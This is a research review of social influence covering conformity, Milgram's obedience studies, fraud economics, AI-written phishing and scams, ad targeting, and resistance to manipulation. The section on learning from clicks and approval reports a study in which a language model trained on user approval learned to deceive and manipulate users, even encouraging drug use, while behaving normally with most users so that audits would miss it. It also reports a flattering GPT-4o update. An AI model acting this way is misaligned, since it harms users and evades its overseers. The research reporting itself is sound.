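Letting people answer in private separates compliance, which is going along with a group in public, from acceptance, which is coming to believe the group is right. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier version of the line task in which 43% of answers were wrong when participants spoke aloud, 12.5% when they answered privately after hearing the others, and 1% when there was no group pressure. By these figures, about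 30 percentage points of the effect were compliance and 11 or 12 were acceptance. Another study found a smaller drop between public and private answers, from 58% to 33%. The private figures could understate acceptance, because someone who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and resist the group for that reason.

Learning from others is more sensible on harder tasks. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which paying participants for correct answers roughly halved conformity on an easy task and increased it on a difficult one. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense, because a person who badly wants the right answer should ignore a group that is plainly wrong and listen to one that may have noticed something she missed.

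### Agreement among AI advisers

Software can produce a unanimous group at almost no cost, and several experiments have tested whether people conform to one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people in Japan make 50 predictions each, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

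Agreement among advisers made people more likely to follow them, but simply adding advisers did not. The table shows how often people changed their first answer to match the majority of a five-adviser panel.

| Prediction | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Wanting a second date | 65% | 42% | 28% |

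One dissenter clearly reduced switching in the last two tasks, but the fall in the income task was not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random, and advisers agree more often on easy cases, where they are also more likely to be right, so much of the switching was good judgement. But people also followed the panel when it was wrong. In the income task with three advisers, people who started with the correct answer kept it 60% of the time if one adviser dissented and 21% if all three disagreed with them. Giving the advisers human names, faces and a chatty tone had no significant effect on how often people followed them or on how accurate people's final answers were.

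In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people from the UK and the US in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest when all three agents disagreed with the participant, and slowest when one disagreed and two agreed. Opinions on questions of value changed less. Lee and Lee attribute the effect to the pattern of agreement rather than to what the agents said, but three opponents also make more opposing arguments than one does, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Some participants noticed that the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordination and became more resistant to changing their opinions.

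Moral judgements are a harder test of conformity because there is no fact that the advisers could know better than the participant. For *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people in Russia a series of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Some answered alone. Others answered after hearing from six actors on a video call, an "AI" that stated its choice, or an "AI" that also gave a short philosophical reason. The "AI" was a set of recordings that a hidden assistant played. Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, and that the AI without reasons influenced them less.

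That comparison is uncertain because each condition had only about 40 people, too few to show that two effects are equal, and because the paper's definition of its conformity measure seems to contradict itself. The difference between public and private answers is more informative. Participants also wrote each answer on a form, and 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones in the human group, compared with fewer than 3% with the AI. People told the group what it wanted to hear, but had no such reason to please an AI. Any influence the AI had was therefore probably acceptance, which is more likely to last after the conversation ends.

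An artificial ally can also influence people by accepting an argument. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants became more receptive to an argument when another AI agent in the conversation, apparently in the same position as themselves, accepted it. Street swindlers have long used an accomplice in the crowd for the same purpose.

### Milgram's orders

In the early 1960s, at Yale University, the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied how people respond to direct orders, which Asch's groups had never given. He recruited people for what he called a study of punishment and learning. Each participant played the teacher, testing a "learner" in another room on pairs of words and pressing a switch to give him an electric shock for every mistake. The switches went up in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, and his cries and protests came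 from a tape. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prompts, beginning with a polite request to continue and ending with the statement that the teacher had no other choice.

*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which about 65% of participants went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram ran more than twenty versions, and the results varied greatly. The table gives results for some of the versions in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*.

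| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else presses the switch and the participant assists | 92.5% |
| Learner heard but not seen | 65% |
| Run-down office with no visible link to Yale | 47.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree with each other | 0% |

*Meta-Milgram* combined 21 of Milgram's versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and put the overall obedience rate at 43.6%. Most versions had 40 participants or fewer, so modest differences between them, such as the gap between Yale and the run-down office, may be due to chance.

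Ethics committees would not allow Milgram's full experiment today. Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. In its main condition, 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment. Of Milgram's participants who passed this point, 79% continued to the end. If the same share of those ready to go on in Burger's study had continued, about 55% of his participants would have reached 450 volts. Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse, and they obeyed about as often as the rest. This conflicts with Asch's findings and with the version of Milgram's experiment in which two people refused. One refusal by a stranger may not be enough to reduce obedience, or 150 volts may be too early for it to have an effect.

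### Did they believe it, and why did they continue?

Historians who studied Milgram's archive have weakened the simple account. According to Lönnqvist's summary of their findings, the film used in teaching favoured the most dramatic cases of obedience, interviewers pressed participants to explain themselves in terms of obedience, and many participants doubted that the shocks were real. *Meta-Milgram* notes that recordings also show the experimenter often going well beyond the four prompts. Some participants counted as obedient had therefore argued at length before complying.

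The most important problem with Milgram's result is that some participants doubted the learner was really being hurt. In his own follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed the learner was in pain and another 24% thought he probably was. Perry and colleagues reanalysed the unpublished data in 2020 and found that participants who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse to continue. People who answer a questionnaire months later may claim to have had doubts because this excuses what they did. Even so, the 65% obedience rate probably overstates how many would knowingly have hurt a stranger.

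Milgram explained obedience by an "agentic state", in which people stop feeling responsible for their actions and see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. The main rival explanation holds that participants continued because they identified with the research and thought it worth an unpleasant hour. *Shock Treatment* points out that Milgram reconciled participants to what they had done by convincing them that causing suffering was acceptable in the name of science. That argument could only comfort people who already valued science.

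Much of the table fits both accounts. For example, an experimenter on the telephone is both a weaker authority and a weaker reminder of a shared project. The prompts are a better test, because only the fourth is plainly an order. In Burger's replication, nobody who heard the fourth prompt continued. This is evidence against blind submission, but it is weaker than it might seem, because only people who had already resisted three prompts heard the fourth.

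On balance, identification explains more than the agentic state. The idea that participants stopped feeling responsible does not easily explain why some sweated, argued and tried to help the learner. But other factors may also contribute to obedience. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a recent test of the agentic state, lists several, including the awkwardness of openly defying an authority, surprise at being given an unexpected role and the tendency to carry on with what one has begun.

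### Small requests and excessive ones

The foot-in-the-door technique, which has commercial uses, is to ask for a small favour before asking for a large one. In 1966 the psychologists Freedman and Fraser telephoned Californian housewives and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in their homes listing the household products. Of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had not been called before. The usual explanation is that people who have helped once start to see themselves as helpful.

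The opposite technique, the door in the face, starts with a request that almost everyone will refuse. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and 17% agreed. Among students first asked to do two hours a week of unpaid counselling for at least two years, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. The smaller second request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. A direct replication published by Genschow and colleagues in 2021 also found the effect.

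In meta-analyses, the average effects of the foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques are much smaller than in the famous studies. Both techniques have a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 with compliance, or a d of about 0.2 to 0.4. When about half of people agree, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a rise from 45% to 55%. Beaman and colleagues found in 1983 that nearly half of the foot-in-the-door studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. Feeley and colleagues reported in 2012 that the door-in-the-face technique made people more likely to say yes but had no significant effect on whether they kept their promise. It is therefore more useful for getting a signature on the spot than for getting volunteers to turn up later.

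### How fraud combines these pressures

In a typical fraud, somebody claims to be from the victim's bank, says thieves are emptying the account, and asks the victim to move the money at once and tell nobody.

Impersonators pose as an authority or a contact whom the victim has good reason to trust. Banks do ring customers about suspicious payments, so a victim who trusts such a call is following a rule that usually works. Urgency gives her a reason to act before she has checked, but it needs the false identity to be effective. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's test of dark patterns, messages urging people to hurry did not increase sales, probably because a customer who misses a shop's deadline loses only a bargain, while a victim who misses one set by a supposed fraud department fears losing her savings.

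A fraudster who demands secrecy cuts the victim off from anyone who might object. Asch's participants conformed much less often when one other person disagreed with the majority, and a victim who mentions the call to her daughter may hear similar disagreement. The demand often comes with a plausible excuse, such as an investigation into the bank's own staff. Small first steps can add to the pressure, since a victim who has already confirmed her address and moved £50 has begun to cooperate.

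In 2024, fraudsters stole about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by faking a group video call. An employee in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but sent the money after joining a call with AI-generated fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The setup resembled Asch's experiments, in which one real participant sat among confederates, except that these confederates appeared to be the employee's superiors and coworkers.

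### How a tiny response rate can pay

Suppose a swindler sends 10 million messages for $2,000 in total, and one recipient in 100,000 loses $500. The 100 victims bring in $50,000. In general,

profit = messages × (response rate × gain per victim − cost per message).

The fraud breaks even when the money gained from victims equals the cost of sending the messages. At $0.0002 per message and $500 per victim, that requires one victim in every 2.5 million messages.

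Real spam campaigns can have very low response rates. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that was advertising an online pharmacy by email, and redirected some of its links to a harmless copy of the shop. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases in 26 days. Most of the emails never arrived, and about one in three million of those that did led to an attempted purchase. The emails advertised pills, so the rate for outright fraud may differ.

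People respond much more to messages that fit their situation. In a study of anti-phishing training, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. The share who clicked on the link ranged from 1.8% for a message about an email password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. By the end, more than half had clicked at least once. Clicking does not always lead to a loss, but these figures suggest that susceptibility is not confined to a small gullible minority. Someone with a 2% chance of clicking on any one message has a 64% chance of clicking on at least one in fifty, if the chances are independent.

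### What the loss figures measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before. The US Federal Trade Commission, which counts consumer fraud separately, received 2.6 million reports that year, with reported losses of $12.5 billion.

Such totals are the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss per victim, so they do not by themselves measure how easily people are fooled. In the invented example, 99.999% of recipients lost nothing. If the swindler sends twice as many messages next year and people are no more credulous, losses will still double.

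A few very large losses also dominate the total. About 38% of the people who reported fraud to the Commission in 2024 had lost money. These roughly one million victims lost an average of about $12,600, but the median loss was about $500. A single loss of $500,000 adds as much to the total as a thousand median losses.

Many victims do not report fraud because they are ashamed or see no point in complaining. The Commission has tried to adjust for this, and its estimates of true losses in 2023 range from $23.7 billion to $158.3 billion, depending on the assumptions. An increase in reported losses may therefore come from more fraud, larger individual losses or more willingness to report.

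### Cheaper conversations

Even before language models, scammers could send messages with little effort, but talking to the people who replied took much more work. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used this difference to explain why some fraudulent emails are implausible. An absurd story puts off sceptical people at the start, so the swindler doesn't waste hours on somebody who will never pay.

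Suppose the 10 million messages bring 2,000 replies, of which 100 end in a payment. If each conversation costs $20 in labour, the total is $40,000 and the profit falls from $48,000 to $8,000. If software can hold the conversations for $1 each, the profit is $46,000. AI could therefore make fraud more common even if it is no more convincing than a human swindler, because schemes that used to lose money would become profitable.

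Some evidence suggests that AI-written phishing is also convincing. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% of those sent emails that an AI system had written for them individually clicked on a link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% of those sent a generic message clicked. The gap shows the value of tailoring the message to the person, which the AI did without an expert's time. When Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11% clicked.

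Longer deceptions depend on trust built over days or weeks. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in romance and investment scams and concluded that 87% of the labour consisted of structured conversation, which a language model could take over. They then had 22 volunteers chat for a week with partners who were either human or AI, without knowing which. The volunteers trusted the AI more and complied with its request 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the sample was so small. The request was also harmless, so the result may not apply when a stranger asks for someone's savings.

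## Targeting individuals and learning from their responses

Targeting means using data about people to choose whom to influence, or to tailor the influence to each person, as some phishing emails do. Choosing whom to influence matters to anyone who cannot contact everyone. It is easy to do badly, because the people most likely to buy, vote or renew are often not the ones whose behaviour a message would change.

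### Predicting a purchase and predicting a response

Suppose the newspaper can afford to post 10,000 letters about its annual plan. Type A readers buy the plan 90% of the time with or without a letter. Type B readers buy it 20% of the time without a letter and 35% of the time with one. If the newspaper uses a model that predicts purchases to choose recipients, it sends the letters to type A, and 9,000 recipients buy, but the letters cause none of those sales. If it sends the letters to type B instead, 3,500 recipients buy, 1,500 of them because of the letter. A manager who compares the two sales totals will conclude that the first mailing went better.

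A model of treatment effects picks type B. For people with characteristics x, it estimates

τ(x) = purchase rate with the letter − purchase rate without it.

A letter's effect on a reader is harder to learn than a purchase rate. A purchase model can learn from every past reader, because each one either bought or did not. But a reader either gets the letter or doesn't, so no record shows what the same reader would have done otherwise. The newspaper has to send letters at random and compare groups of similar people who did and did not get one, which takes far more data.

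With 1,000 readers, of whom about 40% buy, the newspaper can estimate the purchase rate to within 3 percentage points. If it sends the letter to a random half of them, it can estimate the average effect to within 6 points. If it then compares the letter's effect on the younger half of its readers with its effect on the older half, the margin of error for the difference is 12 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take 16 times as many readers.

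### Which students to remind

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared several targeting rules using an experiment at community colleges in New York. The colleges sent texts and emails to randomly chosen students who had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who renewed by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then asked how much of this gain the colleges would have kept if they could have reminded only half of the students.

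One rule used a causal forest, a method for finding groups of people who respond differently. It drew 3,000 random samples of students and repeatedly split each sample by characteristics such as age or grades, so that the effect of the reminder differed as much as possible between the groups. To estimate the effect on a particular student, it compared reminded and unreminded students who were often in the same group as that student. The researchers tested each rule on students whose results they had not used to build it.

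| Which half gets the reminder | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to renew without one | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simpler model | about 75% |

The simpler model did best. It first predicts how likely each student is to renew without a reminder, which is comparatively easy, and then assumes that the reminder multiplies everyone's odds of renewing by the same amount. If the odds rise by 35%, for example, a student with a 5% chance of renewing goes up to 6.6%, one with a 50% chance to 57.4%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.2%. The rule therefore gives priority to students with a middling chance of renewing. The 95% intervals for the two best rules overlap (60% to 77% for the forest and 67% to 84% for the simpler model), so it is less certain that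 the simpler model beats the forest than that both beat chance.

Reminding the students least likely to renew did worse than choosing students at random, even though they seem to need reminders most. Some of them had probably dropped out, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled. Choosing the students most likely to renew worked well, but it would have failed if many of them had been like the newspaper's type A readers, and the colleges needed an experiment to find out whether they were. Athey and colleagues cite similar findings that companies do considerably worse when they target the customers most likely to leave than when they target those most likely to respond.

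Text messages cost very little, and the researchers found no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone, so the colleges would do best to remind everybody. Targeting is more valuable when the intervention is expensive, such as a home visit or a discount. A student with a low estimated effect may still need help, but this reminder is unlikely to provide it.

### Ads for introverts and extraverts

Companies can also show different messages to different people. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes, the pages and topics users had marked as interesting. In a database of personality tests, for example, people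 who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and those who liked "Making People Laugh" extraverted.

The first campaign sold beauty products to women, with some ads designed for introverts and others for extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, a preference for novelty over convention. The table gives purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

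| Audience | Matching ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty products, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Overall, matched ads led to 54% more purchases of beauty products and 31% more installations of the app than mismatched ads. In absolute terms, matching produced about five more beauty purchases per 100,000 women. It did not change how many women clicked on the beauty ads.

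But an advertiser without personality data would show everyone the ad that worked best overall, rather than deliberately show people the wrong one. For the beauty retailer, the best ad overall was the one for introverts. With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, matching would have beaten it by only about 11%, and this gain comes from a difference among extraverts that could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so matching would have added nothing.

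The third campaign, for a puzzle game with an introverted audience, compared a tailored ad with the company's standard one. The tailored ad raised installations from 0.32% to 0.37% of people reached. This comparison is more realistic, but the tailored ad may also have been more effective for everyone, introverted or not. Matz and colleagues present evidence that this does not fully explain the increase.

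The comparisons themselves are also a problem because Facebook does not assign ads to people at random, as Eckles, Gordon and Johnson pointed out in a 2018 letter to the journal that published the study. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then selects who in that audience sees each ad, favouring people it predicts will respond.

This can make one of two equally good ads look better. Suppose half of an audience buys 2% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, whichever ad they see. If frequent buyers make up 70% of the people who see the first ad and 30% of those who see the second, the purchase rates will be 1.7% and 1.3%, and the first ad will appear 31% more effective. In the crossword campaign, the ad for people high in openness reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and 8,926 in the other, so the ads did not spread evenly, though budgets or prices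 could also explain the difference.

The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) reports the same uneven delivery in a more recent test. It advises advertisers that such tests are still useful for predicting which ad will perform best on the same platform with the same settings. But they cannot establish that the ad's content, rather than the choice of people who saw it, caused the difference in performance.

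### How much targeting adds to the best single message

Language models have made it easy to write a separate message for each type of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), early versions of ChatGPT wrote ads and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral outlooks. Of 33 tests of whether people preferred messages that fitted them, 30 showed a preference for the fitted messages and 20 were statistically significant.

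Most of these tests asked people to rate messages, and many compared a message for one type of person with a message for another. The final study compared personalised ads with generic ones and asked people how much they would spend, though nobody had to pay. People who saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw a generic ad, but when everyone rated both ads, the difference was $58. For trainers, the differences were about $5 and $2, and neither was significant.

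Other studies of political ads also rely on ratings. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that people rated ads as more persuasive when the ads fitted their personality. An earlier paper, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, estimated that tailoring would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. People counted as persuaded if they rated the ad above the middle of a five-point scale, which is much weaker evidence of persuasion than a changed vote. Ratings also don't always match behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

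A better test compares targeted messages with the best single message and measures opinions on the issue itself. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues did this in 2023, in a study that MIT News summarised. They showed video ads about immigration reform or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, trained a model on which ads had worked for whom, and then tested the model's choices on over 5,000 more people.

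Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. If the best ad moved opinion by 3 points, a targeted one would move it by up to about 5. Adding further characteristics, such as age and moral values, brought no more benefit. The advantage varied greatly between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment. A campaign may gain something from sorting people into a few broad groups, but the results offer little support for buying detailed personal profiles.

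AI-written messages have done less well in this kind of test. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4's messages tailored to people's politics and demographics were no more persuasive than its best untargeted message. A 2025 experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but that customised messages were not demonstrably better than a single generic one. In conversations, too, personal information added less than one point on a 100-point scale. Only one study in Hölbling and colleagues' review explicitly used personalisation, so their average provides almost no evidence about its effect.

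The results for donations are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals that fitted the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals in both. An advertiser who relies on guesses about people therefore has to weigh the gain from being right against the loss from being wrong. If a guess is right with probability p, personalising pays only when

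p × gain from a correct match > (1 − p) × loss from a mismatch.

If a mismatch costs twice as much as a match gains, the guesses have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

On this evidence, targeting is modestly more persuasive than sending everyone the best single message in some campaigns, and not measurably more persuasive in others. One reason is that different groups tend to respond to the same political argument in similar ways, which leaves few differences for targeting to exploit. Another is that the best single message is hard to beat. A campaign that has never tested its messages might gain more from finding its best one than from matching messages to people.

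### Are some people easier to influence?

Psychologists sometimes treat susceptibility as a trait, like extraversion. *Susceptibility to social influence predicts behavior on Facebook* argues that campaigners could use it to choose whom to target. Matz and colleagues cite research linking agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and cooperative, with a broad susceptibility to persuasion. They suggest this may explain why their ads for agreeable people worked no better on that group than other ads did.

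To show that some people are easy to influence in general, researchers would have to expose the same people to several kinds of influence, such as defaults, group pressure, arguments and fraud, and check whether those who gave in to one also gave in to the others. Most experiments test only one kind, and show that some people give in to it more readily than others, as Asch's participants did. But someone who hates to contradict a group of strangers may still be able to hang up on a swindler.

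The situation greatly affects how often people give in, as shown by the different messages in the hospital phishing study and the single dissenter in Asch's groups. Knowledge of a subject also protects people, but only on that subject. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a recent study of deceptive AI arguments in which the effects depended on participants' existing beliefs, their knowledge of the topic and how much they cared about it.

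Comparisons between groups can also mislead, because the same push has a larger effect on people who are closer to the point of deciding. In the reminder example, it raised the chance of renewing by 1.6 percentage points for students who started at 5% and by 7.4 points for those who started at 50%. That nearly fivefold difference came from the students' starting points, not from how easy they were to influence.

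With that caution, there is some evidence about particular groups. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments. In the financial aid study, the causal forest most often divided students by characteristics that included age, grades and the number of courses taken, but this does not show whether older students responded more or less than younger ones.

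Among people who complain to the US Federal Trade Commission about fraud, those in their twenties are more likely to have lost money than those in their seventies, though the older victims typically lose more. These figures don't fit the stereotype that older people are more gullible, but they also depend on whom fraudsters target, who has savings to lose and who complains, so they can't isolate the effect of age on judgement.

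Stress and money trouble are harder to assess, because a person can make bad decisions without being easier to influence. In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, time pressure made people's choices less consistent but also made dark patterns less effective. White and colleagues, however, found that defaults had more effect on people in a hurry.

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, compared low-income Americans surveyed shortly before payday with others surveyed shortly after. Those still waiting for their pay were more inclined to take money sooner, but did no worse on cognitive tests or in the quality of their decisions. This is evidence against the idea that being short of cash generally impairs judgement. Someone facing eviction might still accept a loan she would otherwise refuse, even if she understands the terms, because she has no better option.

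### Systems that learn from each response

A company does not need a theory of who is susceptible if its software can find out by trial and error. Such software repeats three steps:

1. **Act.** It shows a person a message, price or page.
2. **Observe.** It records what the person does.
3. **Update.** It changes its estimate of what works, and uses the new estimate for the next choice.

A simple version of the third step is

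new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate).

Suppose the newspaper's software estimates that a countdown clock produces a sale 10% of the time, and its learning rate is 0.1. A sale counts as 1 and raises the estimate to 19%, while a visit without a sale counts as 0 and lowers it to 9%. The software could keep separate estimates for new and returning visitors, or for morning and evening. It would then come to use the clock in the cases where sales followed it most often, even if nobody at the newspaper knew why.

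More advanced systems also learn how their actions affect what the person will do later, and may sacrifice early gains for larger ones at the end. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such systems for three simple games. Training them on people would have taken far too long, so they trained one neural network to imitate human players and then trained a second, the adversary, against it. They then tested the adversary on new volunteers.

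In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make players prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so it could not simply give the target more wins. The 157 players still chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal wins.

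The adversary did this by timing the wins. It placed the target's wins when the player was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unsuccessful try at the other square, so the adversary put a win on the other square just after they had left it. Players therefore had good reason to prefer the target, because the adversary had given them a misleading sample of evidence in which the target won more often.

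In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared but received no information about how each player was doing. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order.

In the third game, which was about trust, the player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once players had begun to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid random amounts. A second version, trained to make the two sides' earnings equal, produced a smaller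 gap than either the first version or the random partner. The same method can therefore serve the player's interests, depending on the goal its designers choose.

These results show that a machine can learn to steer people by practising on a model of them, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The stakes were a cent at a time, and the adversary controlled nearly everything that players could learn about the game. It also needed a good model of the players. An adversary that had practised on a model built from human data got that model to choose the target 76% of the time, while one that had practised on a standard learning formula managed only 58% against the same model. The first adversary's rate fell to 70% against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the model becomes unreliable when the adversary creates situations unlike those in the original data.

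### Learning from clicks and approval

Advertising platforms target millions of people and learn from their responses. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of Facebook's ad targeting on 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension. For some users, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had selected for them with ads Facebook had shown to other people. Over six weeks, these users' clicks on ads fell by 0.25 standard deviations. Under a more cautious calculation, the overall fall in engagement with ads was significant only at the 10% level.

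Facebook's software seems to have learned from the changed behaviour, because it began showing these users ads that were slightly less targeted. Over 19 weeks, they also spent about 13% less time on the site than the control group, possibly because less relevant ads are more annoying. But the payment they wanted for giving up Facebook for a month did not change detectably, so the study gives no clear evidence that targeting made the site more valuable to them.

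More clicks do not always mean more influence, as eBay found with its search advertising. Software that learns only from clicks or purchases after a click may therefore show ads to type A readers, who would have bought anyway. To find type B readers, it would have to withhold the ad from some people at random and compare their purchases with those of people who were shown it.

Chatbots can learn from approval instead of clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. The model learned to deceive and manipulate them for better ratings, in some cases by encouraging drug use. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest. An audit based on a few typical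 conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. The simulated users were language models following instructions, so the study shows that training on approval can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often real users would reward it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update included several other changes, so the incident can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

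An experiment with real people suggests why ratings might have this effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

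## What helps people resist influence

People who like and trust a flattering chatbot have little reason to guard against it. Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people resist influence when they do have a reason to.

### Two views of credulity

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argues that people cannot understand a claim without briefly believing it, and that rejecting it takes a second step that requires more effort. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people check claims against what they already know and how much they trust the source, and that they more often trust too little than too much.

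In 1990 Gilbert and colleagues showed volunteers statements about the meanings of invented words and told them a moment later whether each was true or false. When a second task distracted the volunteers at that point, they later remembered more of the false statements as true, but did not make the opposite mistake more often. This fits the idea that people believe a statement at first and that distraction stops them from correcting the belief. But people know nothing about an invented word that would help them question what they are told about it. In *Believe It or Not* (2005), Hasson, Simmons and Todorov found that distraction did not have this effect when learning that a statement was false told people something useful.

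Corrections also often leave part of a false belief in place. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects (d of 1.14 to 1.33) but that much of the false belief remained afterwards (d of 0.75 to 1.06). More of it remained when people had thought of reasons the misinformation might be true.

The best evidence for Mercier's view is *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. However, the experiments asked people to judge accuracy, which few do deliberately while scrolling through a feed, and used false stories that fact-checkers had already caught.

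Gilbert's account fits better when people are distracted, know little about the subject and have no reason to doubt the source. This was largely the position of the students in Jones and colleagues' study, who kept trusting a bad adviser when they got no feedback. Mercier's account fits better when people have time and firm opinions, which may be why late campaign contact has so little effect on voters. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because people need something to prompt them to check. For example, a website visitor who distrusts newspapers can still believe a countdown clock.

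### From noticing to resisting

Deliberate resistance takes four steps. A visitor who sees the newspaper's countdown clock has to:

1. notice that the publisher is using it to hurry her;
2. judge whether the hurry is justified, as it would be if the price really were about to rise;
3. want to resist, which she may not if she would be happy with either plan;
4. manage to do so, by finding the monthly plan or leaving the page.

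In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested whether helping people notice manipulation also helps them resist it. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use a manipulative tactic at ten points, such as flattering the user or claiming to remember the smell of bread. Some participants read a briefing on these tactics beforehand. Others had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked and displayed a warning when separate software detected a tactic. Everyone could flag suspicious replies.

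| Help | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

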